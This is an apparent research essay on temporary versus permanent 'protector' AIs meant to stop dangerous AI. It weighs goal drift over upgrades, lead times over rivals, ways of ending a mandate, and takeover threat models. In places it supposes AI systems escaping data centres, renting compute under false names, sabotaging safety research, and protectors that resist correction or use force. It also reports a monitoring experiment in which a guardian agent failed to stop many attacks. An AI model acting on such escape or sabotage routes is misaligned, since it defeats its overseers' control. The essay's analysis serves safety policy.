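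Finnveden and colleagues would put the question to fresh copies of the original AI. But each copy would have to learn a lot of history before it could understand the question, and whoever summarized that history could influence the verdict. They would therefore brief several copies in different ways, let them discuss the case, and check whether their verdicts depended on the order of the arguments. A less-informed copy could also review a better-informed copy's conclusion and object if it broke a rule that the original AI would never have wanted to break. But such an objection wouldn't show which copy is right, since a judge from 1750 would have objected to many conclusions that people later reached for good reasons.

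If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was "suboptimal but definitely non-catastrophic" and avoid the subject in future. A protector may have no such option, because everyone may die if it wrongly allows a new kind of AI, and it may have to use force against most of humanity if it wrongly forbids the implants.

The most extreme remedy is for the institution to stop new questions from arising by halting progress in philosophy and, if necessary, in technology and society as well. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted complete stagnation. They don't recommend this, and they hope few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions.

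Halting moral inquiry and new technology would do enormous harm. Without moral inquiry, nobody could correct the founders' mistakes. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future could make permanent some errors that people can't yet see. Without new technology, there would be no new cures, and humanity might never leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years. A protector that had to prevent all this change would need to police philosophers and chemists as well as AI developers, a far broader mandate than stopping dangerous AI.

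### How quickly the risk must fall

Since any constant yearly risk makes failure certain in the end, a protector can last for ever only if its risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough. Let h₁ be the chance that it fails in the first year, h₂ the chance that it fails in the second year if it survived the first, and so on. Then:

chance of never failing = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

As long as no single year makes failure certain, this product is above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and shrinks by 1 per cent of its value each year. The yearly risks then add up to 0.1, and the chance of never failing is about e^(−0.1), or 90 per cent. Small changes to this pattern make a large difference over long periods:

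| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of lasting 200 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% each year | 91.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| The same, but never falls below 0.001% | 91.7% | 82.3% | About 1 in 24,000 | Zero |
| 0.1% in year 1, half of that in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.6% | Zero |

The protector in the bottom row is certain to fail eventually but will very probably last a million years, so "for ever" is a stricter standard than anyone needs. The middle row shows how much damage a tiny risk can do if it never goes away. In the top row, most of the danger comes early, so a 200-year mandate is only about one percentage point safer than a permanent one. An end date therefore adds little safety if the protector's risks fall like this and a great deal if they don't, and its makers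 won't know in advance whether they will.

Some risks might fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could start with only enough stability to last a few decades, then use that time to learn how to build more stable AIs and so extend its expected life to centuries and beyond. It could also fix each weakness it noticed. If people eventually invented every important technology, it would face fewer surprises.

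But a protector can only learn from mistakes it survives, and it probably wouldn't survive the worst one, which is letting through a hostile superintelligence. More copies and more frequent resets can't remove a flaw in the original AI. Improving the protector's design also doesn't make the people who want to evade it less inventive.

It would also be hard to tell whether the risk was falling. A hundred years without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the average yearly risk had been below about 3 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a failure. Tests and near misses would provide some evidence sooner, but mostly about dangers that somebody had thought to look for.

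### Immortal things that change

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an AI would keep its values just because it doesn't die. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of a book by MacAskill, he observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, and yet their values often change greatly. Software is also roughly immortal, but it "consistently rots". He also doubts that AIs will keep their values in a separate module that learning can't affect.

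The comparison with nations is the weaker one, because a nation's people change and nobody can restore it to an earlier version, whereas an institution made of software can be restored. Software rot is more worrying. Old programs usually stop working because the operating systems and devices around them have changed, and programmers then alter the code to keep up. Restoring a protector's old code wouldn't solve this problem, because the world would still have changed. The protector would have to either fall out of date or accept changes that might affect its goals.

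Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* suggests that global governance may make the whole world system more likely to decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he decides that he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that is competent but has bad values. A worldwide protector could decay and let dangerous AI through, or it could stay competent but have bad values, and people may be unable to correct it. In his review, he adds that any central power strong enough to limit competition while people deliberate could itself lock in values. That warning applies equally to a temporary stabiliser and a permanent guardian.

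Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, considers lock-in a real possibility, but also one of the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history. He thinks technology could remove many of the things that have always destabilized regimes, including ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and governments' inability to see everything that goes on. He is less sure it could remove attacks from outside. He suggests competition might end if one power got far ahead, the great powers made an enforceable deal, or space settlements proved easier to defend than to attack, but he is "far from confident" in this reasoning. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming dominance from the start.

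Karnofsky also notes that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to choose it, and that a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent. This makes Bostrom's worry about endless pauses more serious, because each renewal of a temporary mandate is another chance to choose lock-in.

### Machines that make their own parts

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up much of Landry's reasoning, argue that an AI that maintains itself cannot stay safe, however well its makers align it at the start. Ellen's post *The convergent dynamic we missed* explains the process, which they call substrate-needs convergence.

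Hardware wears out, so an AI that runs without human help has to make its own replacement parts. It is then a changing population of parts, programs and factories. All of these have side effects on their surroundings, and some of those effects happen to help the parts that cause them last longer or multiply. Those parts become more common without anyone planning it, as in natural selection. But what helps machines is often bad for people. Making silicon chips, for example, requires temperatures above 1,400°C, and the chips run best in extreme cold. Landry and Ellen conclude that the machines would gradually turn the Earth into a place that suits them and kills every human. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

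The AI could try to remove harmful parts, but it can remove only those it detects. The rest survive and spread, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps. The crucial step is that an AI would always need more control to preserve its goals than any system can have. The summary illustrates this with two physical systems. The atoms in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so physicists can predict the gas's pressure. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny measurement errors grow until predictions of their paths fail. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't foresee the effects of its actions well enough to control them.

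The summary doesn't prove this step, and without a proof the conclusion doesn't follow. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender replied that people first had to understand the argument's overall shape. One commenter accepted that some error is almost inevitable, but saw no reason why small errors must build up until the whole system fails, since people already run many systems with very low failure rates. Control also doesn't always require detailed prediction. A thermostat will keep a room at 20 degrees next month even though nobody can forecast next month's weather.

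Another reader, replying to Ellen's post, suggested that a large population of copies could keep checking one another's software and switch off any that had changed, which would leave almost no variation for natural selection to act on. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about computer viruses that might arise by accident. Biological viruses evolve because of copying errors, but digital error correction can almost eliminate such errors in computers. Ellen answered that correcting a flipped bit is simple, and that success at it doesn't carry over to correcting an AI's false beliefs or the combined effects of many automated factories. That is a good answer, because even a perfect copy of a mandate doesn't settle what the mandate means. But it shows only that the problem is hard, while Landry and Ellen's argument requires it to be impossible.

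They also disagree with their critics about speed. The reader argued that deliberate design changes the world much faster than natural selection does. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. In its mathematical model, natural selection can be extremely slow when well-adapted variants start out rare, and a system that directs its own search for improvements adapts faster if it learns well enough. But such a system could also drift faster, and the paper concludes that developers may need to limit these searches and hold back unverified improvements. In support of Landry's 500 years, Ellen notes that machines can reproduce in days to months and reuse existing code. These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but they don't yield a specific number of years.

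Lastly, the reader suggested that an aligned AI that found the argument true could spend far less than 500 years making the world safer and then shut itself down. Ellen objected that this assumes the AI would still be aligned by then. An end date that people can enforce would at least not depend on the AI accepting the argument by itself.

A later post, *Designing for perpetual control*, compares a permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, and says the resemblance grows the longer the AI must stay safe. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a perpetual motion machine is impossible only in that it must run without outside energy, while a protective AI can use outside energy to repair itself and correct its errors. No law of physics prevents its yearly risks from adding up to a small total. One commenter also pointed out that the same logic applies to humanity, which also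 keeps learning and might destroy itself.

Even if Landry and Ellen are right, their argument applies only to machinery that can keep going without people, not to a protector that depends on human engineers for its chips and electricity. Those engineers could also stop the protector. Finnveden and colleagues want AIs to do every essential job, because human workers might rebel or change their minds. The makers of a permanent protector therefore have to decide whether to trust people or machines with its upkeep. Human upkeep would be easy to arrange for ten years, but over ten thousand years it would make the protector only as reliable as the societies that maintained it.

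### Binding the next version

A long-lived protector will probably need upgrades, and each version will have to pass the mandate on to the next. Patell and Guest (2026) describe this succession problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It might build an AI that refuses to help with such an attack, but that AI could still help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Each version would therefore also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee.

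Patell and Guest expect it to be extremely difficult to keep an AI faithful to a protective mandate indefinitely, since developers can't yet make even one system refuse reliably. The risk of losing the mandate also accumulates over upgrades. If each upgrade has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the mandate, the chance that it survives 100 upgrades is about 37 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent would require each upgrade to succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time. Some failures may also be hard to notice. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that changes to an AI's hardware or basic software can alter the conditions that keep it safe, even when its intended behaviour stays the same. Later versions may then reuse the altered components.

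Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could stop improving its AIs, so that it would never have to test a system smarter than its testers. Or it could improve them in small steps, using several fast copies of the old version to check each decision of a slightly stronger new one. But a protector can safely stop or go slowly only while it can hold back everyone else's AI development.

A way to keep an AI faithful to its mandate indefinitely would bring its own dangers. Patell and Guest point out that people may need to modify an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and a guarantee that binds every later version would, by design, make this harder. The same technology could also lock in malicious principles. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2005) that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession, and that the great technological danger is anything that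 helps solve the problem of succession. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis that found a smaller effect, with the average dictator staying in power only four years longer without ageing. But dictators also fall to coups and invasions, which a dominant AI might be able to prevent.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that rewrites its own learning machinery must never "optimize away the capacity to be changed". That seems to conflict with a mandate that nobody can alter. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Each version of the protective AI would then pass on to the next a duty to obey the voters, who could redefine "unsafe AI" as the world changed. It would still have to preserve the meaning of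 a free vote and avoid influencing the result.

Formation Research, which studies lock-in, agrees that digital error correction could keep an AI's control stable indefinitely, and regards this as a danger. It suggests building in regular restarts or a limited lifespan, so that other people or AIs get a chance to change things. But it concedes that this fails if the AI can modify its own architecture. A protector that upgrades itself would have to pass the limit on its lifespan to every new version, along with its other instructions.

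## Can the protector stay ahead of the AI systems it is meant to stop?

A protector that never upgraded would never have to pass its mandate on to a new version, but other people's AI would keep improving and overtake it. The protector could improve itself to keep up, but it would risk goal drift at every upgrade. Or it could hold everyone else back, which would mean controlling chips and research as well as dangerous systems. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already dominates the world and so has plenty of time to decide, but most of the proposed protectors would start with only a lead over their rivals.

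### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a protector is a year ahead of its nearest rival when it starts work, and never changes. The rival will catch up after a year if it keeps up its pace. The protector might contain a somewhat stronger AI for a while, since it would probably have more chips and the backing of governments. But unless AI progress stalls, or the protector also holds its rivals back, it can't do its job for much longer than it keeps its lead, even if its mandate lasts 200 years.

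Leads in 2026 are short. The easiest lead to measure is that of the best commercial models over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release.

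The gap in hacking ability seems to be a little wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts the general gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see beforehand.

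AI systems can get much better at hacking within a few months. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder simulations. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, OpenAI's two Astra models broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A protector's makers would have badly underestimated the Astra models if they had judged the danger by GPT-5.6 Sol.

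The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's safeguards were off. A protector would be watching, so the result doesn't show that an Astra model could get past one.

These figures compare models that companies have released to the public, so they don't measure the lead a protector would have. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government-backed protector might also have far more computing power than any company, and the distribution of chips gives some idea of how much that would help. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per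 cent to China. Yet the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind the best public American one. A sevenfold advantage in chips evidently doesn't guarantee a long lead, though rival companies split the American chips and use many of them to serve customers. Nobody has tried using most of them for one project, let alone one that could also sabotage its competitors.

The advantage of a large stock of chips also shrinks quickly. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If the world's total capacity grows at the same pace, a protector that starts with half of it and adds none will have about 3 per cent after three years.

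### Upgrading under pressure

A protector that improves as fast as its rivals can keep its lead for as long as upgrades preserve its goals. Going by Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 matched the best models about twelve weeks after Claude Fable 5 did. A protector that needed a new version every three months would need 40 upgrades in ten years and 800 in two centuries. If each upgrade had a 99 per cent chance of preserving its goals, they would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting through a ten-year mandate and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of lasting through a 200-year one.

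Better testing would raise the 99 per cent, but the protector's makers can test a new version only for as long as their lead over rivals lasts. If rivals are three months behind and the makers spend two months checking each new version before switching it on, the version in use is only one month ahead. If they spend six months, a rival may be running something stronger than the protector before the replacement has been checked. A sudden advance by a rival would tempt the makers to test less, even though they would then need the largest and least familiar upgrade.

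The makers of a protector with a ten-year mandate could give it as large a lead as they can over other AI systems, upgrade it a few times with great care, and plan to retire it before the lead runs out. This works only if something else is ready to take over by then. A protector with an indefinite mandate has to stay ahead of other AI systems for as long as it operates, or else stop their development.

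### From chips to research

Stopping the race makes a fixed protector much more attractive, since nobody has to test any upgrades. Governments could also start with fairly modest controls. A commenter on Seth Herd's forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argued that they could pause AI for decades by controlling only the most advanced chip factories. The factories would stop improving the hardware and build every new AI chip to require a regular supply of one-time codes from an international body. Stolen chips would become useless once their codes ran out.

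Herd said he would be "shocked" if such locks held against a skilled government that physically possessed the chips. His more important objection was that the world probably already has enough computing power to build AGI once researchers find some better algorithms. By his recollection, algorithms for neural networks had improved about as fast as hardware since 2013. The reader accepted that the plan would fail if a single actor could gather enough existing chips.

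Progress in algorithms is an especially serious problem for a long mandate. Suppose that every year it halves the computing power needed for a dangerous system. A system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and a single chip would be enough in twenty. There must be a limit, but nobody knows where it is. At first the protector could watch just a few hundred large data centres. Later it would have to watch every office with a server room, and eventually people's homes.

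To avoid that, the protector would have to stop people from finding better algorithms. It would need to control AI research and decide what to do about work in mathematics or neuroscience that might suggest a better way for machines to learn. It would also have to police much alignment research, because people who understand exactly how a neural network works can often build a better one. If people copied human brains into computers instead of building AGI, as Soares suggests, the protector would have another kind of powerful mind to judge.

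Like the Gatekeeper, the protector would then block the research that could end its own mandate. It could license a few trusted laboratories to continue, but they would have knowledge that everyone else lacked, and the protector would have to stay ahead of them too.

Holding people back also gets harder once thousands of them have downloaded a model, because nobody can recall the copies. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking AI from people who would misuse it. If he is right, a protector that started work now could limit future models, but it would have to accept today's models or search private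 computers for them.

### When a stronger attacker loses

A protector can contain an AI cleverer than itself if that AI has to get past several independent obstacles. Suppose a rogue AI has to escape from its data centre, get hold of money, rent computers under a false name, recruit people and build a weapon, with a 30 per cent chance of success at each step. It would succeed at all five only about once in 400 attempts. Because each failure may give it away, the protector can often shut it down long before it succeeds. But if it can make a thousand attempts without anyone noticing, it has about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

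Defenders also have an advantage if the attacker needs a lot of resources, because they would start with most of the chips, factories and soldiers. They can share what they learn, so that an attack that works on one company fails against the next.

All this helps little if the attacker has several ways to win and needs only one. If the world has no defence against engineered plagues, an AI that can make one can still win, no matter how many layers of computer security there are. The balance between attack and defence can also differ between fields, and people who have tried to estimate it tend to think biology strongly favours the attacker at present.

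The outlook may be better in cybersecurity, but probably not right away. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could attack Firefox by exploiting security fixes that had not yet reached users. The defenders had already fixed the flaws but could still have lost, because distributing the fixes took time. In October 2026 companies disclosed so many critical security flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the strain on emergency teams looked like the system working. He expected the rise in discovered flaws to level off, though only after a long time.

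If Lambert is right, the world most needs protection during the years when attackers find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A temporary protector would suit that period well, but it would not suit a field where attackers permanently have the advantage.

The law makes the protector's job harder too. A rogue AI can break into computers, steal money and blackmail people, while a protector that answers to a company or government is supposed to obey the law. What the protector can do depends on the kind of organization it belongs to. A private security firm can defend its clients' systems but has few powers outside them. A police force can generally act only within its own territory and after somebody has broken a law, so it might have no grounds to act against an AI that gained power entirely by legal persuasion. An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. But a lawful protector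 can get money, staff, public trust and official cooperation that a rogue AI would have to steal or fake.

The owner of a dangerous AI may not want it stopped, either because they don't think it is dangerous or because they hope it will take over. Governments with enough political support can already shut such a project down before it launches. An aligned protector doesn't change this much, because without that support it must either leave the project alone or break the law. If it breaks the law, it may soon need enough power to resist everyone who objects.

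A rogue AI might also attack before it is ready. If its developer is about to replace it, it may prefer a poor chance of winning to none. An early attack would let defenders practise on a weak attacker and would warn the public. But defenders can't rely on getting one, because a patient AI might spend years making itself useful to companies and governments before it did anything suspicious.

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) tested a monitor in a small experiment, reported in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. They set up teams of AI agents in five simulated environments, including a travel agency and a small software company. One corrupted agent in each team tried to persuade the others to take one of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files. The researchers then added a "Guardian Agent" that read the messages between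 the agents and ended the session if it classified any agent's behavior as malicious.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the guardian | Relative fall with the guardian | Attacks that would still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70b | 82% | 55% | About 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 27% | About 55% |
| Mistral | 59% | 63% | About 22% |
| Command-R | 49% | 30% | About 34% |

The guardian didn't noticeably reduce the quality of the agents' ordinary work. It helped every model tested, but even in the best case more than a fifth of the attacks would still get through. The models are old by 2026 standards. Nöther and colleagues present the guardian as a starting point for better defences, to be tried against more advanced attacks. Unlike any real protector, it could stop everything at the first sign of trouble without harming anyone outside the simulation.

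### Using AI to restrain AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes staying ahead as a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already control safely to improve safety, which lets them control the next, more capable generation. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If AI speeds up work on more powerful systems while safety research still moves at human speed, he expects disaster unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or people hold development back a great deal.

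Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety" describes many uses for AI besides stopping rogue systems. AIs could do alignment research, forecast how dangerous the next model will be, and look for signs of rogue AI activity. They could help governments negotiate agreements and design chips that report how their owners use them. They could also inspect a laboratory without revealing its secrets. More forceful uses include hacking dangerous projects to shut them down and supporting armies that enforce a ban.

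Better computer security could make a protector both less necessary and less effective, because the flaws that let a rogue AI break into a laboratory also let a protector break in and stop a dangerous project. Carlsmith hopes that AI might make all software secure, if enough code can be mathematically verified. Rogue AIs would then find it much harder to spread, but a reckless developer's computers would be secure too, and the protector would need inspectors, a power cut or soldiers to stop the work.

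Carlsmith doubts that people should look for a single pivotal act. A very large number of smaller improvements by many people and AIs might make the world just as safe, and he calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". This partly answers Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because a thousand weak systems that each make some part of the world safer might together do what none could do alone. But they would have to finish before somebody launched a system that could defeat them all, and a thousand separate improvements may take longer than a single act such as burning the GPUs.

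He would try to do most of this work in a "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to improve safety dramatically but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions could make this stage last longer. If people can hold back development only for a limited time, he thinks they should do it then, because AI would help less during an earlier pause. His rough plan is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, and get the AIs to do as much useful safety work as they can. He hopes "things are a lot better after that".

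A protector made up of such systems could stabilise the situation only temporarily. Its makers would deliberately keep it below the level at which it could take over, so it could not hold out indefinitely against rivals who went beyond that level. Carlsmith isn't sure that people will get to use a sweet spot at all, "and especially not, for long". AISI's results suggest a reason for this doubt. If one generation of models always fails a test and the next always passes, developers may go through the sweet spot between two releases and find out afterwards.

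Carlsmith also takes seriously the worry that developers may fail to get the AIs' best work or to judge it correctly, and that the AIs may deliberately sabotage safety research while doing other work well. As he understands them, MIRI's leaders expect AI to be either too weak to help with alignment or too dangerous to use until humans have made much more progress, so they would rather halt development and make people smarter first. Carlsmith thinks giving up on AI's help now would be extremely foolish, but he admits that a plan to race ahead and stop just before AI becomes too dangerous "justifiably" invites scepticism.

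### If everybody has one

Herd's post considers a case where alignment works but people still fail to agree on a protector. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because this seems easier than giving them good values and partly because the people in charge like power. If progress is fairly gradual, these AGIs won't be able to melt the world's GPUs overnight. They would have to sabotage rival projects through hacking and then monitor everyone, which might fail or start a nuclear war, so their owners may decide against it. More and more people then get an AGI that can improve itself. Eventually somebody tells one to hide, build factories, make itself far more intelligent and take over.

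Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others even though all would do better by cooperating. The players can't build trust over many rounds, because whoever attacks first probably wins and there is no second round. He fears that the winner will be the worst person in the game, since decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

Even without any assumption about who wins, the number of players matters enormously. Suppose each owner has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of ordering such an attack, independently of the others:

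| Owners of a self-improving AGI | Chance of an attack within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 9% | 36% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Herd mentions the standoff among the nine countries with nuclear weapons as a similar one that people have survived so far. He later added that a handful of governments with superintelligent AIs could probably survive too, but "not indefinitely".

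One reader found a contradiction in the argument. If the first AI to attack wins, its owner can stop all later rivals, so a pivotal act must be feasible. If a pivotal act is too hard, even a successful attacker can't stop somebody else from building a new AI and displacing it. Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but worried about who would use them and how much bloodshed would result. His reply removes most of the contradiction. An attacker who doesn't care how many people die has more options than a protector that has to leave everyone alive, so a first strike may work for the attacker even if a pivotal act is too hard for the protector.

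The claim that the attacker can hide is weaker. Herd imagines the attacker building factories underground or far from Earth if necessary. That takes materials, energy and time, and other owners would have AGIs looking for this kind of activity. If they usually found it early, striking first would be too risky. Nobody has evidence on whether AIs of that strength would find it. Open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models, which does support Herd's expectation that AI will spread, at least until somebody restricts it.

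Another reader doubted that anyone would carry out a pivotal act. It would be illegal, and AI companies generally obey the law and showed no sign of planning one. Governments were more likely to try, but the United States didn't stop the Soviet atomic bomb project, even though doing so might have preserved its monopoly. The reader thought nobody should be more than 80 per cent confident that the US would block every rival in time, and didn't want any country or laboratory that succeeded to rule the world for ever. The reader also warned that if an AI sabotaged dangerous projects before the public believed in the danger, nearly everyone would unite to shut it down. The AI could become "the most hated thing on the planet" and would have to fight the people it was protecting.

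A third suggestion was to share the wealth from AI widely enough that nobody would gain much by attacking. Herd thought this might keep the peace among a few AI owners, who could then stop anyone else from joining them. He didn't expect it to restrain teenagers and "other malcontents", who don't always attack for gain.

Herd changed his forecast after the discussion, and now thought the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky, because the alternative was obviously worse. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and have their AGIs enforce it with as little force as possible. They would then use the same AGIs to work out how to give an AI good values, and launch a sovereign AI before someone ruthless took control. This protector would be temporary, because Herd didn't trust its owners to keep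 the peace among themselves for long. But it could finish its job only by giving control of the world to an AI that people might not be able to correct afterwards.

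## How would a temporary mandate end, and what would follow it?

Herd's protector would finish its work by launching a sovereign AI, so somebody would have to decide when that AI was fit to take over. Writers on protective AI usually give this decision a sentence or two. People who draft treaties to limit AI have had to think harder about how a halt would end, because governments will want to know before they agree to one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight existing agreements on weapons and the environment. None has a provision for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

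A protector's mandate could end on a fixed date, when people meet a condition such as proving that a successor is safe, when they vote to end it, or when the AI has finished one particular act.

| What ends the mandate | Who judges | If the world isn't ready | How someone could abuse or extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody | Protection lapses unless somebody renews it | Developers prepare for the day; governments renew out of caution or habit |
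| A condition | Experts, or the protector itself | The mandate continues, perhaps for ever | Companies build systems to pass the test; opponents make the test harder |
| A vote | Citizens or governments | It depends on what happens if the voters can't agree | Whoever is ahead calls the vote early; the protector sways the voters |
| Completion of one act | The operators, or the AI | Nothing is left to protect people | The operators find another act for the AI to perform |

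### Dates and tests

Anyone can check whether a mandate's end date has arrived, but a mandate with a fixed date ends whether or not the danger has passed. Finke adds that developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to build at full speed, so whoever enforces the limits may have to police the preparations too. Lobbyists can also time their campaigns to the deadline. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was two days from expiring in February 2021 when a five-year extension took effect. If governments left a protector's renewal that late, nobody would know until the last few days whether to prepare for a handover.

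A mandate that ends when a condition is met can follow the danger more closely, if people can state the condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, suggests some possible conditions for lifting a halt. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in their field, and there would need to be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Countries would also need strong controls on misuse and a shared, closely monitored AI project.

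Somebody then has to decide whose agreement makes a consensus. Finke considers having governments ask a council of experts to estimate the chance that unrestricted AI development would wipe out humanity within, say, 25 years. Governments could easily reject the council's answer, because some might worry more than the council about mass unemployment and others might accept more risk. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can fully explain the outputs of an AI above a certain level of ability, but Finke doesn't think any single achievement of this kind would make AI development safe.

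Companies would also work to pass the test whether or not this made their systems safe. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A successor that passed every private test might fail just as quickly in the world, when it would already be in charge of protecting everybody.

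A mathematical proof would be harder to dispute. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no general procedure can verify the safety of an arbitrary AI after somebody has hacked it. That doesn't rule out a proof for a particular AI designed with the proof in mind. The paper also shows that such checks are manageable over a limited number of steps. A successor with a short mandate would therefore be easier to verify than a permanent one, but people would have to repeat the check before every renewal.

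Governments could also end the protection after some years without a serious AI accident. Finke points out that anyone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause accidents on purpose. A decade with no serious accidents under the protection is also poor evidence of what would happen after it ended.

### When the voters can't agree

A vote lets people weigh things that no test measures, such as how much they resent the inspections. Much then depends on what happens by default if they disagree. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty describes a council, at first just the United States and China, which must unanimously approve any fundamental change. A conference reviews the treaty every three years, but the halt continues unless both countries want to lift it. Finke recommends the opposite default, an agreement that would end after five years unless the parties had accepted conditions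 for relaxing it or agreed to extend it by two years.

Under MIRI's rule, either country could keep the protection going forever by refusing to end it. Under Finke's, a few governments could end it by refusing to extend it, although he would consider letting a smaller group of signatories decide. The choice between the rules depends on whether people are more afraid of an unsafe AI or of a guardian they can't dismiss.

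A single country could also leave. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, and the other members could use that time to make sure the country didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke suggests four months. Builders have put up a data centre for frontier AI in about that time, so a longer notice period might let a country outside the agreement catch up before the members could respond. Both rules assume that a government can act on its decision to leave. If a protective AI could switch off that government's power stations, the right to withdraw would be of little use unless the AI's goals included respecting it.

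Finke leaves the final conditions to a new organisation, which would propose them during the first five years, while the limits were already in force. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose signatories committed themselves to research because they weren't yet sure enough to commit to particular measures. The makers of a protector could likewise give it a short first mandate, during which people would work out how the next one should end. Goertzel similarly suggests relaunching the nanny with a better condition for giving up control, but he would accept a condition that the nanny itself had devised. People should be wary of letting a protector set the conditions for ending its own mandate.

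### A guard that must let its replacement in

Goertzel's nanny has to suppress any technology that threatens its ability to do its job, and it must also hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. These requirements conflict, because somebody has to build and test the more intelligent AI before the handover, while the nanny is still supposed to suppress such technology. Goertzel's answers to critics make the conflict sharper. When one critic asks how the nanny would spot a technology smarter than itself in time to "nip it in the bud", he replies that it would be like a friendly and very intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. He tells another critic that the nanny's goals include remaining smarter and more powerful than any human for the whole 200 years.

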